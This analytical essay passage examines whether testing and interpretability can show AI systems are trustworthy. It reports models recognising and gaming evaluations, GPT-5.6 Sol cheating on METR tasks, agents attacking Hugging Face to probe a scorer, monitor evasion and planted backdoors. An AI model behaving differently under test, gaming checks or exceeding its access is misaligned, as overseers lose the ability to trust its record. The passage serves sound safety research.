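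A study by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang, which MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI tools increased coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and that downloads did not rise to match. We would expect this if people could not review and test the extra code fast enough, but it does not prove that review was the obstacle, because some of the extra code may have been less useful.

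When people can't check everything, they can check a random sample. Suppose a company has 10,000 AI-written reports, and its staff examine 300 chosen at random and find no errors. By the 3/n rule, fewer than about 1 per cent of the 10,000 are likely to be wrong. Distribution shift is not a problem, because the sample comes from the reports the company will use. But almost 100 of the unread reports could still be wrong, and the sample doesn't show which ones. A second AI asked to look for them would probably catch some, but it may well miss the hardest cases for the same reason the first one got them wrong, as happened with Knight and Leveson's 27 programs.

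## What tests show when the system can tell it is being tested

Electrons repel one another just as strongly in a power line as in a laboratory, and an aspirin tablet cannot respond to being part of a clinical trial. Researchers can therefore treat what they observe as a sample of what happens when nobody is looking. The parity argument's third premise, that people can observe a learned system in the same way and to the same degree, requires that observations of neural networks also show how they behave when nobody is looking.

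Some of the things we rely on behave differently when they are being tested. A learner may drive more carefully beside an examiner than she will a year later. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted fitting diesel cars with software that detected an official emissions test and fully cleaned the exhaust only during the test. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Repeating the official test would not have revealed this, but researchers in West Virginia noticed the excess when they drove the cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board.

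Evaluation awareness means that a system's behaviour depends on signs that it is being tested. Volkswagen's software was designed to behave this way, but a trained network can learn to do so without anyone intending it. Developers often use the term more loosely to mean that a system recognises a test, whether or not its behaviour changes, so many published figures measure only recognition.

### Two systems that pass the same tests

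Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, states the problem as one of telling two hypotheses apart. Suppose that under hypothesis θ a system follows its instructions in every situation, and under θ′ it follows them only when there are signs of a test. Let E be a testing regime, meaning a fixed procedure for giving the system inputs and recording what it does. Let P_θ(D) be the probability that this procedure produces a particular record D if θ is true. If

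P_θ(D) = P_θ′(D) for every possible record D,

then no record that E produces can favour either hypothesis over the other.

His theorem assumes that evaluators observe only a finite number of situations, that the system can respond to signs that accompany testing, and that two hypotheses give the system's responses the same probabilities in every situation the evaluators observe but different probabilities in some others. Any record of the tests is then equally probable under both hypotheses. A record's probability depends on the probabilities of the evaluators' inputs and the system's responses. The inputs come from the same procedure under both hypotheses, and the responses have the same probabilities by assumption.

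The argument depends mostly on the third assumption, which can hold even for systems that don't respond to signs of testing. Block's lookup-table machine, for example, would match a sensible person in any hour-long test. Evaluation awareness makes the gap in testing harder to fill. When distribution shift or a shortcut hides a fault, evaluators can add the missing cases, such as X-rays from a third hospital. When a system can tell it is being tested, the missing case is one with no signs of a test, and evaluators can include it only if the system can't tell their test from ordinary use.

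Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with a simulation in which a program has to cross a grid without stepping in lava. In the tests, every bridge has visible guardrails. In use, only half of them do, though the lava is just as deadly. One program always avoids the lava, while another takes a risky shortcut whenever it finds few guardrails. Over 100,000 runs in test conditions, the first failed 0.009 per cent of the time and the second 0.008 per cent. In use, the first failed 0.024 per cent of the time and the second 48.381 per cent.

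He also trained a small language model to behave in one harmless way when its prompt announces an evaluation and in another harmless way when it doesn't. This proves that such systems are possible, but it doesn't show how often ordinary training would produce them, because he produced this one deliberately.

Tests are still informative, as Santos-Grueiro explicitly says. They reveal failures and measure how a system behaves under the conditions tested. Passing a test is also evidence against any hypothesis under which the system would probably have failed. An evaluator therefore learns less from a pass if a badly behaved system would probably have passed too.

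### What fifty passes are worth

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that a system behaves well only when it recognises a test, and a 99 per cent chance that it always behaves well. If it is the first kind, it recognises each test with probability r, passes the tests it recognises and fails the others. After n independent passes, Bayes' theorem gives the probability that it is the first kind as

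0.01rⁿ / (0.01rⁿ + 0.99)

If the system always recognises tests, r is 1 and the answer is still 1 per cent after any number of passes. If it recognises 90 per cent of them, it would pass 50 in a row only about once in 200 attempts, because 0.9⁵⁰ is roughly 0.005, so 50 passes reduce the answer from 1 per cent to about 0.005 per cent. If it recognises 99 per cent, 50 passes reduce the answer only to 0.6 per cent, and reaching 0.005 per cent would take more than 500 passes.

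The passes also have to be independent. If all 50 tests share the same telltale feature, the system may recognise all of them or none. If it has a 90 per cent chance of recognising the whole set, 50 passes provide no more evidence than one, and the probability falls only to 0.9 per cent.

The 1 per cent at the start is invented for the example. A real evaluator would have to estimate it from other evidence, such as how developers trained the system, how similar systems have behaved in use, or what researchers can learn about its internals. The better the system is at recognising tests, the more her conclusion depends on that evidence and the less on the passes.

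Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how much behaviour can differ between testing and use. Let V be the largest difference in the probability of any action, and let I be the mutual information between the signs the system observes and whether it is in a test, which measures how much those signs reveal. With I in natural units,

V ≤ √(2I)

If the signs give no information, I is zero and the behaviour can't differ between tests and real use. Suppose an ideal guesser sees everything the system sees, in equal numbers of tests and real uses. If she can tell which is which 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance, the probability of any action can differ by at most 10 percentage points. If she is right 95 per cent of the time, it can differ by up to 90 points. A 10-point difference might be tolerable for an assistant that occasionally exaggerates, but it would be far too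 large for an action that could crash an aircraft.

### How often models recognise a test

Several measurements suggest that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is becoming more common. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, reported that it rose from 2 per cent to 20.6 per cent during one experimental training run. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) warn in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that this awareness has already influenced the results of some tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its makers intend.

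They use the word "metagaming" for reasoning about how someone will grade or oversee a task when nothing in the task raises the matter. The version of their post on OpenAI's site reports that, as the company trained o3 and newer models to be more capable, such reasoning increased in alignment tests, capability tests and games. We would expect this if working out how a task is graded helps a model score well on it. If so, developers may keep producing evaluation awareness without meaning to.

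System cards, which the companies publish about new models, show a similar trend. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. Later figures come from automated audits, in which one AI system puts another through scenarios designed to bring out bad behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 scored highly for evaluation awareness in 43 per cent of the audit transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5.

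A high score means that signs inside the network linked a specific choice the model made to its treating the situation as a test, so the figures cover more than recognition. But as cheema complains, they don't show whether awareness made the choices better or worse, or by how much. An evaluator who learns that awareness affected 43 per cent of the transcripts still doesn't know whether to raise or lower her opinion of the model.

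OpenAI reports in its card for GPT-6.2 Astra that the model showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. The blogger thezvi quotes this in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* and concludes that, unless OpenAI changes course, we should assume future versions will always know when they are in a test. This is only an extrapolation, but it matters because passing tests could not show whether a system that recognised them all behaves differently in use. Passing would still be informative if the system recognised only most of them.

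Counting how often a model mentions a test can miss cases where it recognises the test but doesn't say so. Such a count may also confuse a model's tendency to distinguish tests from real use with its ability to do so. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, a study for the UK's AI Security Institute, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) examined the two separately in four models acting as research assistants in a simulated AI company. The study's main question was whether the models would sabotage safety research.

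*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to estimate something like r in the Bayesian example. The benchmark measures how reliably each model recognises tests and how easily models can recognise each test. The second measurement may be more useful to an evaluator, because she can replace a test that models easily recognise even if she can't change the model.

### Better and worse behaviour under test

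A model may behave better when it recognises a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) found some evidence of this in a scenario that tempts models to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of attempts, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a line saying that the scenario was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose cheating rate fell from 57 to 53 per cent. The experiment took a couple of days and used one scenario, and peralice calls it very tentative.

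Fable 5.2 also did very well on the author's wider set of scenarios of this type, cheating about a third as often as the next best model, Opus 5.5. But on an ordinary programming task with a badly designed scoring system, it exploited the flaws, and overall it seemed to exploit weak scoring about as much as Opus 5.5 did. Someone who had seen only the first results would have thought it much more honest than it was.

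Telling models whether anyone may be watching can also change their answers considerably. Manodeep Ray, Vivek Srivastava and their colleagues gave ten mostly older models everyday dilemmas in which obeying a rule meant setting aside a value such as sympathy. Fadelli reports in *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* that the models followed the rule more often when a cue suggested that someone might monitor their answers. The average gap ranged from about 5 to 50 percentage points across models. The researchers stated the cue outright, so the experiment measures how models respond to a sign of monitoring, not how well they would notice one.

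A study by two OpenAI researchers, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, found a gap in the opposite direction. They compared how often six models respected warnings in a safety test and in similar situations from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), all six respected warnings less often in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. The models' written reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of test cases and 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of cases from real use.

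This is probably because the models often misjudged what the test was for. They respected the warnings 61.3 per cent of the time when they correctly identified its purpose in their reasoning, and 22.8 per cent of the time when they took it for a test of whether they would resist malicious instructions planted in their material. A model that mistakes a genuine warning for a planted instruction has a reason to ignore it. The wrong guesses may not have caused the whole difference, though, because the cases that misled the models could also have been harder. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match test cases to real ones only approximately and that six models are a small sample.

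So a test score can be too low as well as too high, and an evaluator can't correct it by assuming that models always behave better when tested. An evaluator could allow for a known, constant error, but the error in these tests changes with the model and with what the model identifies as the subject of the test. This is a problem for the third premise even if nobody suspects a model of hiding anything.

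### When a model cheats on the test

METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had a related problem in June with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR gives a model more than 100 programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*). It uses the results to estimate the model's "time horizon", which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time.

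GPT-5.6 Sol often exploited faults in the testing environment or used methods that the task ruled out. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. The estimate of the model's time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts.

| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
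| As failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

If cheating counts as failure, the figure shows how often the model completed a task within the rules. This can underestimate the model's capability, since it might have solved some of the tasks it cheated on honestly if there had been no shortcut. Counting cheating as success shows how often the model got a passing mark by any means, which is weak evidence of whether it could do the work. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

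METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied mainly on the model's scores on other benchmarks and the long-term trend in AI progress to conclude that the model was probably not far ahead of others. OpenAI supplied those scores and had the right to review METR's post, although METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing harmed an outside company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, usually with access to a computer. OpenAI was testing how well the agents could exploit software flaws, and had unintentionally given some of them impossible tasks. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation began communicating, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face.

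METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that the attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the automatic scorer worked, not at stealing the answers. In their reasoning, the agents assumed that the scorer would check how they had reached each answer and reject any obtained improperly. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not set up such a check. As in the study of warnings, the agents' behaviour depended on what they thought the test measured.

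The investigators inferred these motives from what the agents wrote while working. This written reasoning is useful evidence, but it may leave out real causes, as the shoppers' explanations did in Nisbett and Wilson's stocking experiment. METR's staff also had to analyse more than 1,000 very long transcripts in a short time, and relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

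The incident doesn't show how often the same agents would attack someone during ordinary work, where they might not face an impossible task or have a scorer to investigate. But ordinary work also includes automatic checks and tasks that can't be done as requested. Few people would have predicted from the agents' successes on solvable tasks how they would act on an impossible one.

### Dependence without intent

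A system can respond to signs of a test without wanting to fool people, although words such as "awareness" and "cheating" suggest that it does want to. A third program in Santos-Grueiro's grid simulation uses the guardrails to find its way and makes mistakes without them. It does better in tests for the same reason that a pneumonia network does better at a familiar hospital. His language model also relied on superficial cues. When he reworded the prompts that told it which situation it was in, without changing their meaning, it responded as intended in only 15.9 per cent of 2,880 cases.

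A model can also have a good reason to treat a situation as suspicious. Anthropic suggested that recognising tests may be part of how Claude Opus 4.6 recognises attempts to misuse it, as thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Many safety tests consist of someone asking for something harmful under a thin pretext, so a model that learns to notice pretexts will notice many tests. Even in the attack on Hugging Face, where agents tried to disguise how they had reached their answers, they were mostly trying to fool the automatic scorer. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans".

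The theorem applies with or without intent, because the test results would look the same. The difference matters more when evaluators decide what to do next. If a system depends on a particular phrase or format, they can vary the wording and watch the behaviour change. But rewording won't help if the system can work out from the whole situation whether anything real is at stake. Evaluators will then need a situation that is real or very hard to tell from a real one.

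### Realistic tests and monitoring

Developers can build such a test from anonymised records of real conversations instead of invented scenarios. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* reports results from this method for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Thirteen categories of behaviour changed in frequency by a factor of more than 1.5, and for 12 of them the simulation correctly predicted whether the behaviour would become more or less common. Tests using deliberately challenging prompts predicted the direction correctly for only seven, which is about chance.

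This is encouraging evidence that people can still learn how a system will act in use by studying its behaviour. It applies best to behaviour common enough to count, since even 100,000 simulated exchanges would probably miss something that happens once in a million. A setting that seemed real to one generation of models may also look artificial to the next. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) argues that tests must keep becoming more realistic as models get better at recognising them. Infobae reports that a small inconsistency in a simulated tool's response can give a test away.

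Monitoring real use avoids the need to imitate it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave a small group of its staff access to a model designed for long tasks. The model failed in ways that earlier tests had not revealed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring that follows a task from start to finish, and then restored limited access. The failures happened in real work, but restricting access limited the harm they could do.

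The theorem also matters less if monitoring covers every use, because a system that behaves well only when watched will then always behave well. Random checks can have a similar effect if the system can't predict which cases people will check. But both work only if the monitor detects bad behaviour. According to OpenAI's card, as quoted by thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests. Some actions also do damage before anyone can respond.

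METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly. OpenAI had caught the behaviour and told METR, which suggested that OpenAI would probably notice more dangerous tendencies too. METR added that it could become more worried if later models showed far fewer problems, because they might only have learned to avoid detection. Evaluators of a model that may recognise its tests have to find out why its record improved, whereas a cleaner record is normally enough to make a drug or an aircraft more trustworthy. METR thinks no traditional test before release can settle why a model's record improved.

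## What looking inside a model adds today

Researchers hope that examining a model's internals will show whether a cleaner test record means better behaviour. This matters for the parity argument, which concludes that unexplained internals give people no further reason not to rely on a system whose behaviour they have checked. If an inspection could reveal a fault that the checks missed, someone who has only checked behaviour lacks evidence that might change her mind. How much evidence she lacks depends on how well inspection methods work.

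### Reading and changing a network's activity

A language model's layers are made up of simple units called neurons, each of which produces a number called an activation as the model processes text. The simplest way to read activations is a linear probe. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* explains this method with an imaginary network of three neurons. A researcher gives the network many texts about cats and averages each neuron's activations, which gives (0.8, 0, 0.35). She can then score a new text by multiplying each of its activations by the matching average and adding the results. A text that produces (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) scores 0.48 + 0 + 0.105 = 0.585, while one that produces (0, 0.9, 0.1) scores 0.035, so the first is more likely to be about cats.

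A probe finds only what the researcher is looking for. Listing everything a network represents is harder, because a concept may correspond to a combination of neurons. If neurons 1 and 2 together stand for "cat", 1 and 3 for "chair", and 2 and 3 for "bread", no single neuron has a clear meaning. Researchers call this superposition. It would let a network represent far more concepts than it has neurons, since 1,000 neurons form almost 500,000 pairs. To separate the combinations, researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the activations as a sum of a few "features" from a very long list. They label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most.

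These labels can be wrong. A feature that researchers labelled "God" responded to vaguely awe-inspiring text and sometimes to text with no apparent connection to religion. Different teams also got different lists of features from the same model. Even a network with random weights, which has learned nothing, can yield features that score about as well on common measures of interpretability as those from a trained network.

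Probes and labels also show only correlations, so a feature may be active whenever a model discusses a topic without affecting what the model writes. To test whether it has an effect, researchers change the feature and watch the output. In 2024 Anthropic's researchers amplified a feature associated with the Golden Gate Bridge, and their model began mentioning the bridge in answers where it was irrelevant, as Exame's *Uma nova teoria pode ajudar a decifrar o ‘pensamento’ da IA* (2026) recounts. Researchers can also switch a part off. In O'Reilly's *Generative AI in the Real World*, Emmanuel Ameisen of Anthropic compares this to finding out how a mouse works, and notes that most people wouldn't analyse an ordinary program this way.

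An intervention can show that a feature affects a model's behaviour rather than merely correlating with it, but it doesn't show that researchers have found the whole mechanism. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), calls the claim that an intervention can change a behaviour much weaker than the claim that researchers have identified the mechanism behind it. Turning a feature up far beyond its normal range shows what it can do, which may not be what it usually does. Switching a part off can make it seem less important than it is, because other parts may compensate.

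Internal evidence can still reveal what tests would miss. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, and a tester who never mentioned 2024 would have seen only secure code. Barez and colleagues describe later work in which simple probes of the model's internals predicted whether the hidden behaviour was active, with an area under the curve above 0.99. A developer could run such a probe while people use the model and stop the model when the probe detects the behaviour. However, the researchers had planted the behaviour themselves, so they knew it was there.

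### Audits of models with planted secrets

Researchers can measure how much inspection helps by hiding a behaviour in a model and asking others to find it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, exploiting flaws in how its training rewarded it, and to conceal that objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it.

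The study shows that people can discover an objective that a model does not disclose. It is weaker evidence for the value of looking inside, because some of its techniques were behavioural. In one, the investigator gets the model to write the user's next message instead of its own reply, and the output may include things the model has learned to withhold when answering as an assistant. Four teams are also too few to separate the value of a tool from the skill of the people using it. In another game that year, Jordan Taylor and colleagues found that investigators could not reliably identify deliberately underperforming models from behaviour alone.

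Human investigators can't repeat such a game once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the investigator. They gave each version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They taught each behaviour with either example conversations or invented documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess, which produced 56 models (14 × 2 × 2). The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation, and succeeded if any was right.

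With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time. The three best tools were all behavioural, and raised this to 58.0, 53.2 and 51.6 per cent. The best one had a second AI write many varied openings, which the model continued as plain text outside the usual conversation format.

The five internal tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, but lowered it by almost four percentage points on models with the stronger training. One tool, which shifted a model's activations in the direction associated with honesty, was harmful overall, and the agent succeeded only 22.3 per cent of the time with it. Models altered in this way often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time following up these false confessions.

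One of the hidden behaviours was scepticism about regulating AI, which appeared when the conversation turned to specific laws. In one model, the agent discovered this by conversation in only 1 of 16 attempts. A sparse autoencoder revealed features related to AI governance and criticism of government, and with this hint the agent succeeded in 8 of 16. With two of the behavioural tools, it succeeded in 15. In another case, features clearly pointed to cheating on programming tests, but the agent failed to work out what they meant. A better investigator might have succeeded, so these figures depend on how well this particular agent used the tools as well as on how much information the tools contained.

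Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, tested when tools for looking inside a model reveal something that the model's own words do not. They trained 720 copies of a small language model to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. Each case listed ten facts, and the rule used one to four of them. A rule might depend on whether oversight was low, logging was off and the estimated risk was above 70. They trained some models to explain their decisions truthfully, some to give a false explanation based on other facts, and some to give no explanation. An AI system then saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others.

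| Extra information given to the predictor | No explanation trained | Truthful explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| The best internal tool | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |

When the models explained themselves truthfully, their explanations were at least as useful as any internal tool. When their explanations were false, or they hadn't learned to explain themselves, the best internal tool improved accuracy by about four or five percentage points. That tool estimates how much each fact contributed to the decision. Most of the others, including sparse autoencoders, made almost no difference and mainly showed which facts the model had read rather than which ones it had used.

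Zhong and colleagues also proved a limit on how much any such tool can help. If I is the information, in natural units, that its output gives about the model's next decision beyond everything the predictor already has, then

gain in best possible accuracy ≤ √(I/2)

If I is 0.005, for instance, the tool can add at most 5 percentage points. A tool that produces thousands of accurate statements about a model still adds nothing if the predictor could have learned as much from the model's behaviour.

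These results favour the parity argument less clearly than they seem to, because the rules in *Pando* were artificial and its models small, and the behavioural tools in *AuditBench* worked best on models that had learned from documents. But the results still show that access to a model's internals is of little use without a way to turn it into predictions. An investigator with a limited budget may learn more from asking better questions than from using current tools for looking inside.

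### How readable networks are

Better tools could change this if networks are easier to read than researchers thought. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the American startup Goodfire, argued that they are in his essay of 15 October 2026, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. In 2023, while working at OpenAI, he had managed to interpret only 1.7 per cent of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. The Hindustan Times reports that, using modern AI tools, he now thinks that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning.

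Cammarata's leading example is a neuron in an older image-recognition network that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. He had helped make it a standard example of a neuron that mixes unrelated concepts, but he now thinks it detects a V shape. It also responds to V-shaped flames and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes push its activity the other way. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports a 30 October revision clarifying that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape.

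Cammarata thinks neurons often acquire a family of related meanings during training. One first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sequence "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last would assume the neuron responded to two unrelated things.

However, a clever person can find a connection between the items in almost any list. In *The Beauty of Something Grown*, published in Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball invents a neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin, and suggests that Italy connects them. To test such an idea, a researcher would have to predict how the neuron responds to things she hasn't tried yet. An Italy neuron should respond to Italian shoes but not to German cars. The V-shape theory is more convincing than a label chosen to fit the original pictures because it also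 explains the flames and the round shapes.

The figure of 70 per cent has a similar weakness, because other researchers might not agree about what counts as one main meaning. This uncertainty is much larger than the sampling error, which for a random sample of 500 would put the true figure between about 66 and 74 per cent. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* also gives Cammarata's estimates for a newer model, Qwen3-32B, where he counts "poles", which separate a neuron's positive activity from its negative activity. He estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. As thezvi warns in *I Can See Everything*, the rise from 1.7 to 90 per cent does not compare like with like.

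Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis and its language-model results preliminary, and says a technical paper will follow. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind and did the earlier work on modular addition, found the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture". He thinks it is too loose about what counts as a neuron with a single meaning, and that several of its examples still mix meanings.

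Nanda also objects that, even if all of Cammarata's labels were correct, knowing what each neuron represents would not be enough to know what the neurons do together. In his deliberately silly example, a neuron that recognises pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with one that represents socks. Cammarata replies, in effect, that each neuron a researcher understands makes its neighbours easier to understand, so the whole may be easier to work out than any isolated part. Nobody has yet shown this for a large model.

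A single layer can be only partly readable. *Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) examines a layer of 3,072 neurons at the end of GPT-2 Small. It names 27 of them and describes how they direct the layer's work, for example by suppressing wrong candidates for the next word. But the knowledge they direct remains tangled across the other 3,040 or so neurons.

### Full understanding or useful tools

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made the best-known case that interpretability is urgent in an April 2025 essay. He called the lack of understanding of how AI works "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology" (quoted in Velocity Eleven's *Tracing Thought in Language Models*). He described a race between interpretability and the growing power of AI, and wanted methods by 2027 that could reliably detect most problems in a model.

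Amodei probably exaggerates how new the situation is. Doctors used aspirin for more than 70 years before anyone could explain it, and Ball points out that engineers built steam engines before they had thermodynamics. But the urgency doesn't depend on whether the situation is new. If models, unlike aspirin, are becoming more powerful every few months and also harder to test, researchers have less time to find another source of evidence.

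Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and the writer Laura Hiscott argued a month later that the mechanistic approach was a mistake. They compared neural networks to other complex systems, such as the weather, which scientists don't try to understand by following every molecule. They thought that a network with hundreds of billions of weights might have no explanation short enough for a person to grasp, and that years of mechanistic work had produced little of practical use. They preferred to start from large-scale patterns in a network's activity that correspond to things like honesty, and learn to monitor and change them.

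Recent results support part of their criticism. *Methodological disaster zone* mentions that sparse autoencoders do worse than even simple baselines on AxBench, a test of methods for detecting concepts in models and steering their output. The modular-addition network has a short explanation, but it performs only one task. In any case, Hendrycks and Hiscott were not defending the parity argument. A researcher who monitors patterns of activity still looks inside the network, even if she can't explain how each part contributes.

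After disappointing results with sparse autoencoders, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind gave up on a nearly complete account of how a network works. In its "pragmatic" programme, researchers start with a practical problem, such as detecting when a model conceals something, and choose a measurable task that stands in for it. They then try the simplest method that might work, such as a linear probe or reading what the model writes, and keep a more complicated method only if it does better.

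In October 2024, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, doubted that anyone would ever interpret what happens inside them, for what he called fundamental reasons. Xataka's *El miedo a la IA nace de nuestra incapacidad* reports that he hoped instead that AI systems would reach their answers through steps people could interpret. He later became a senior adviser to Barez and colleagues' survey, which favours neither complete understanding nor practical tools over the other.

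Under the pragmatic approach, someone deciding whether to rely on a model can use a working probe without waiting for a complete theory. But she has to trust the probe based on its track record, because nobody may be able to explain exactly what it detects. Like the model, the probe may rely on shortcuts or fail under distribution shift.

### Explaining the model and explaining the world

Scientists often want a network to help them understand nature as well as make accurate predictions. They train it on data about a disease or an ecosystem, use software to find which features of the data it relies on, and conclude that those features matter in nature. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) argues that this conclusion doesn't follow, even if the network is perfectly reliable and the explanation of it is perfectly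 faithful.

They describe a chain of three things: the real process that scientists want to understand, a model that predicts its results, and an explanation of the model. The model is reliable if its predictions match the results, and the explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the model computes. Neither requires the model to work the same way as the real process, so even improving both as far as possible wouldn't show that it does.

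Suppose a weather office uses a network that detects rain from street camera footage and is always right. A faithful explanation shows that the network relies on open umbrellas. The office has learned something true about the network and has a reliable way to detect rain, but it would be wrong to conclude that umbrellas cause rain. It avoids this mistake because everyone already knows how rain and umbrellas are related. With a new disease, scientists may not know which features cause the disease and which only accompany it. The transformer that predicted orbits well but got gravity wrong is a real example of this problem.

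Oh and Jin accept that an explanation can suggest what might be happening, though even a suggestion needs support from existing theory, evidence from systems scientists already understand, or the prospect of an experiment. They also accept that reliability alone can justify believing a prediction, so their argument is not an objection to computational reliabilism when people use a network only to predict.

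The weather office learned nothing about the causes of rain, but it did learn when its network is likely to fail, such as at a sunny festival that gives away umbrellas. Someone who wants to rely on a network needs to know how it will behave in new conditions, so a faithful explanation can be valuable even if the network's method has nothing to do with how the world works.

### When internal evidence is needed

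Barez and colleagues list several situations in which people need mechanistic evidence. A model may have aims that do not show in its outputs, or a developer may want to promise that a system is safe in untested conditions. A developer may also need to establish that a model lacks a dangerous ability. A test can show that a model can help make a weapon, but a model may fail the test only because the tester asked in the wrong way.

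Behavioural evidence is weak in these situations, but internal evidence isn't necessarily strong. An inspection can show that a model lacks an ability only if the inspectors would probably have found the ability had it been there. Barez and colleagues recognise that current methods are far from meeting this condition. Most methods for tracing a network's computations explain how it chose one word, whereas a plan may unfold over thousands of words. Researchers may find one route by which a model produces a behaviour and miss others. Even when they have correctly identified a mechanism, changing it doesn't always let them control the behaviour reliably.

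The survey lists false confidence among the field's risks, and partial understanding can easily produce it. Suppose researchers trace how a model answers a few medical questions, find that it retrieves the right facts, and confirm this by switching off the parts involved. Their account may be correct for those questions. But a hospital told that experts have "looked inside" the model may assume they would have noticed anything wrong, even though they examined only one of the many ways the model reaches its answers. People can also find a vivid explanation more persuasive than a test score that covers many more cases.

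Barez and colleagues also point out that many researchers assume understanding a model makes it safer, and that this assumption is largely untested. They recommend using mechanistic methods to supplement behavioural tests, which are faster and cheaper.

### What a clean inspection is worth

An imperfect inspection can still be useful. Suppose again that there is a 1 per cent chance that a model behaves well only when it recognises a test. An evaluator's tool for inspecting model internals catches 80 per cent of such models and wrongly flags 10 per cent of good ones. Among 100,000 models, she would expect these results.

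| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 bad models | 800 | 200 |
| 99,000 good models | 9,900 | 89,100 |

If the tool doesn't flag her model, it is one of 89,300 unflagged models, of which 200 are bad, so the chance that it is bad falls from 1 per cent to about 0.22 per cent. If the tool does flag it, the chance rises to 800 in 10,700, or about 7.5 per cent, which is far from proof but would justify a closer look.

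If the bad models recognised every test, passing tests would not have lowered the 1 per cent chance at all. So a tool that misses one bad model in five can provide evidence that no number of passed tests could, as long as its success doesn't depend on whether the model has recognised a test. A second tool with the same rates and errors independent of the first tool's would bring the chance down to about 0.05 per cent.

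The example also shows what is right in the parity argument's conclusion. An evaluator who hasn't used the tool should still put the chance that the model is bad at 1 per cent. The model isn't more likely to be bad just because nobody has explained it, and in this sense unexplained internals are no further reason against relying on it. But if she would accept a risk of at most 0.5 per cent, she should reject the model if it hasn't been inspected, and could accept it if an inspection finds nothing wrong. If a tool like this exists and costs little, a developer who doesn't use it gives up evidence that could change the decision in either direction.

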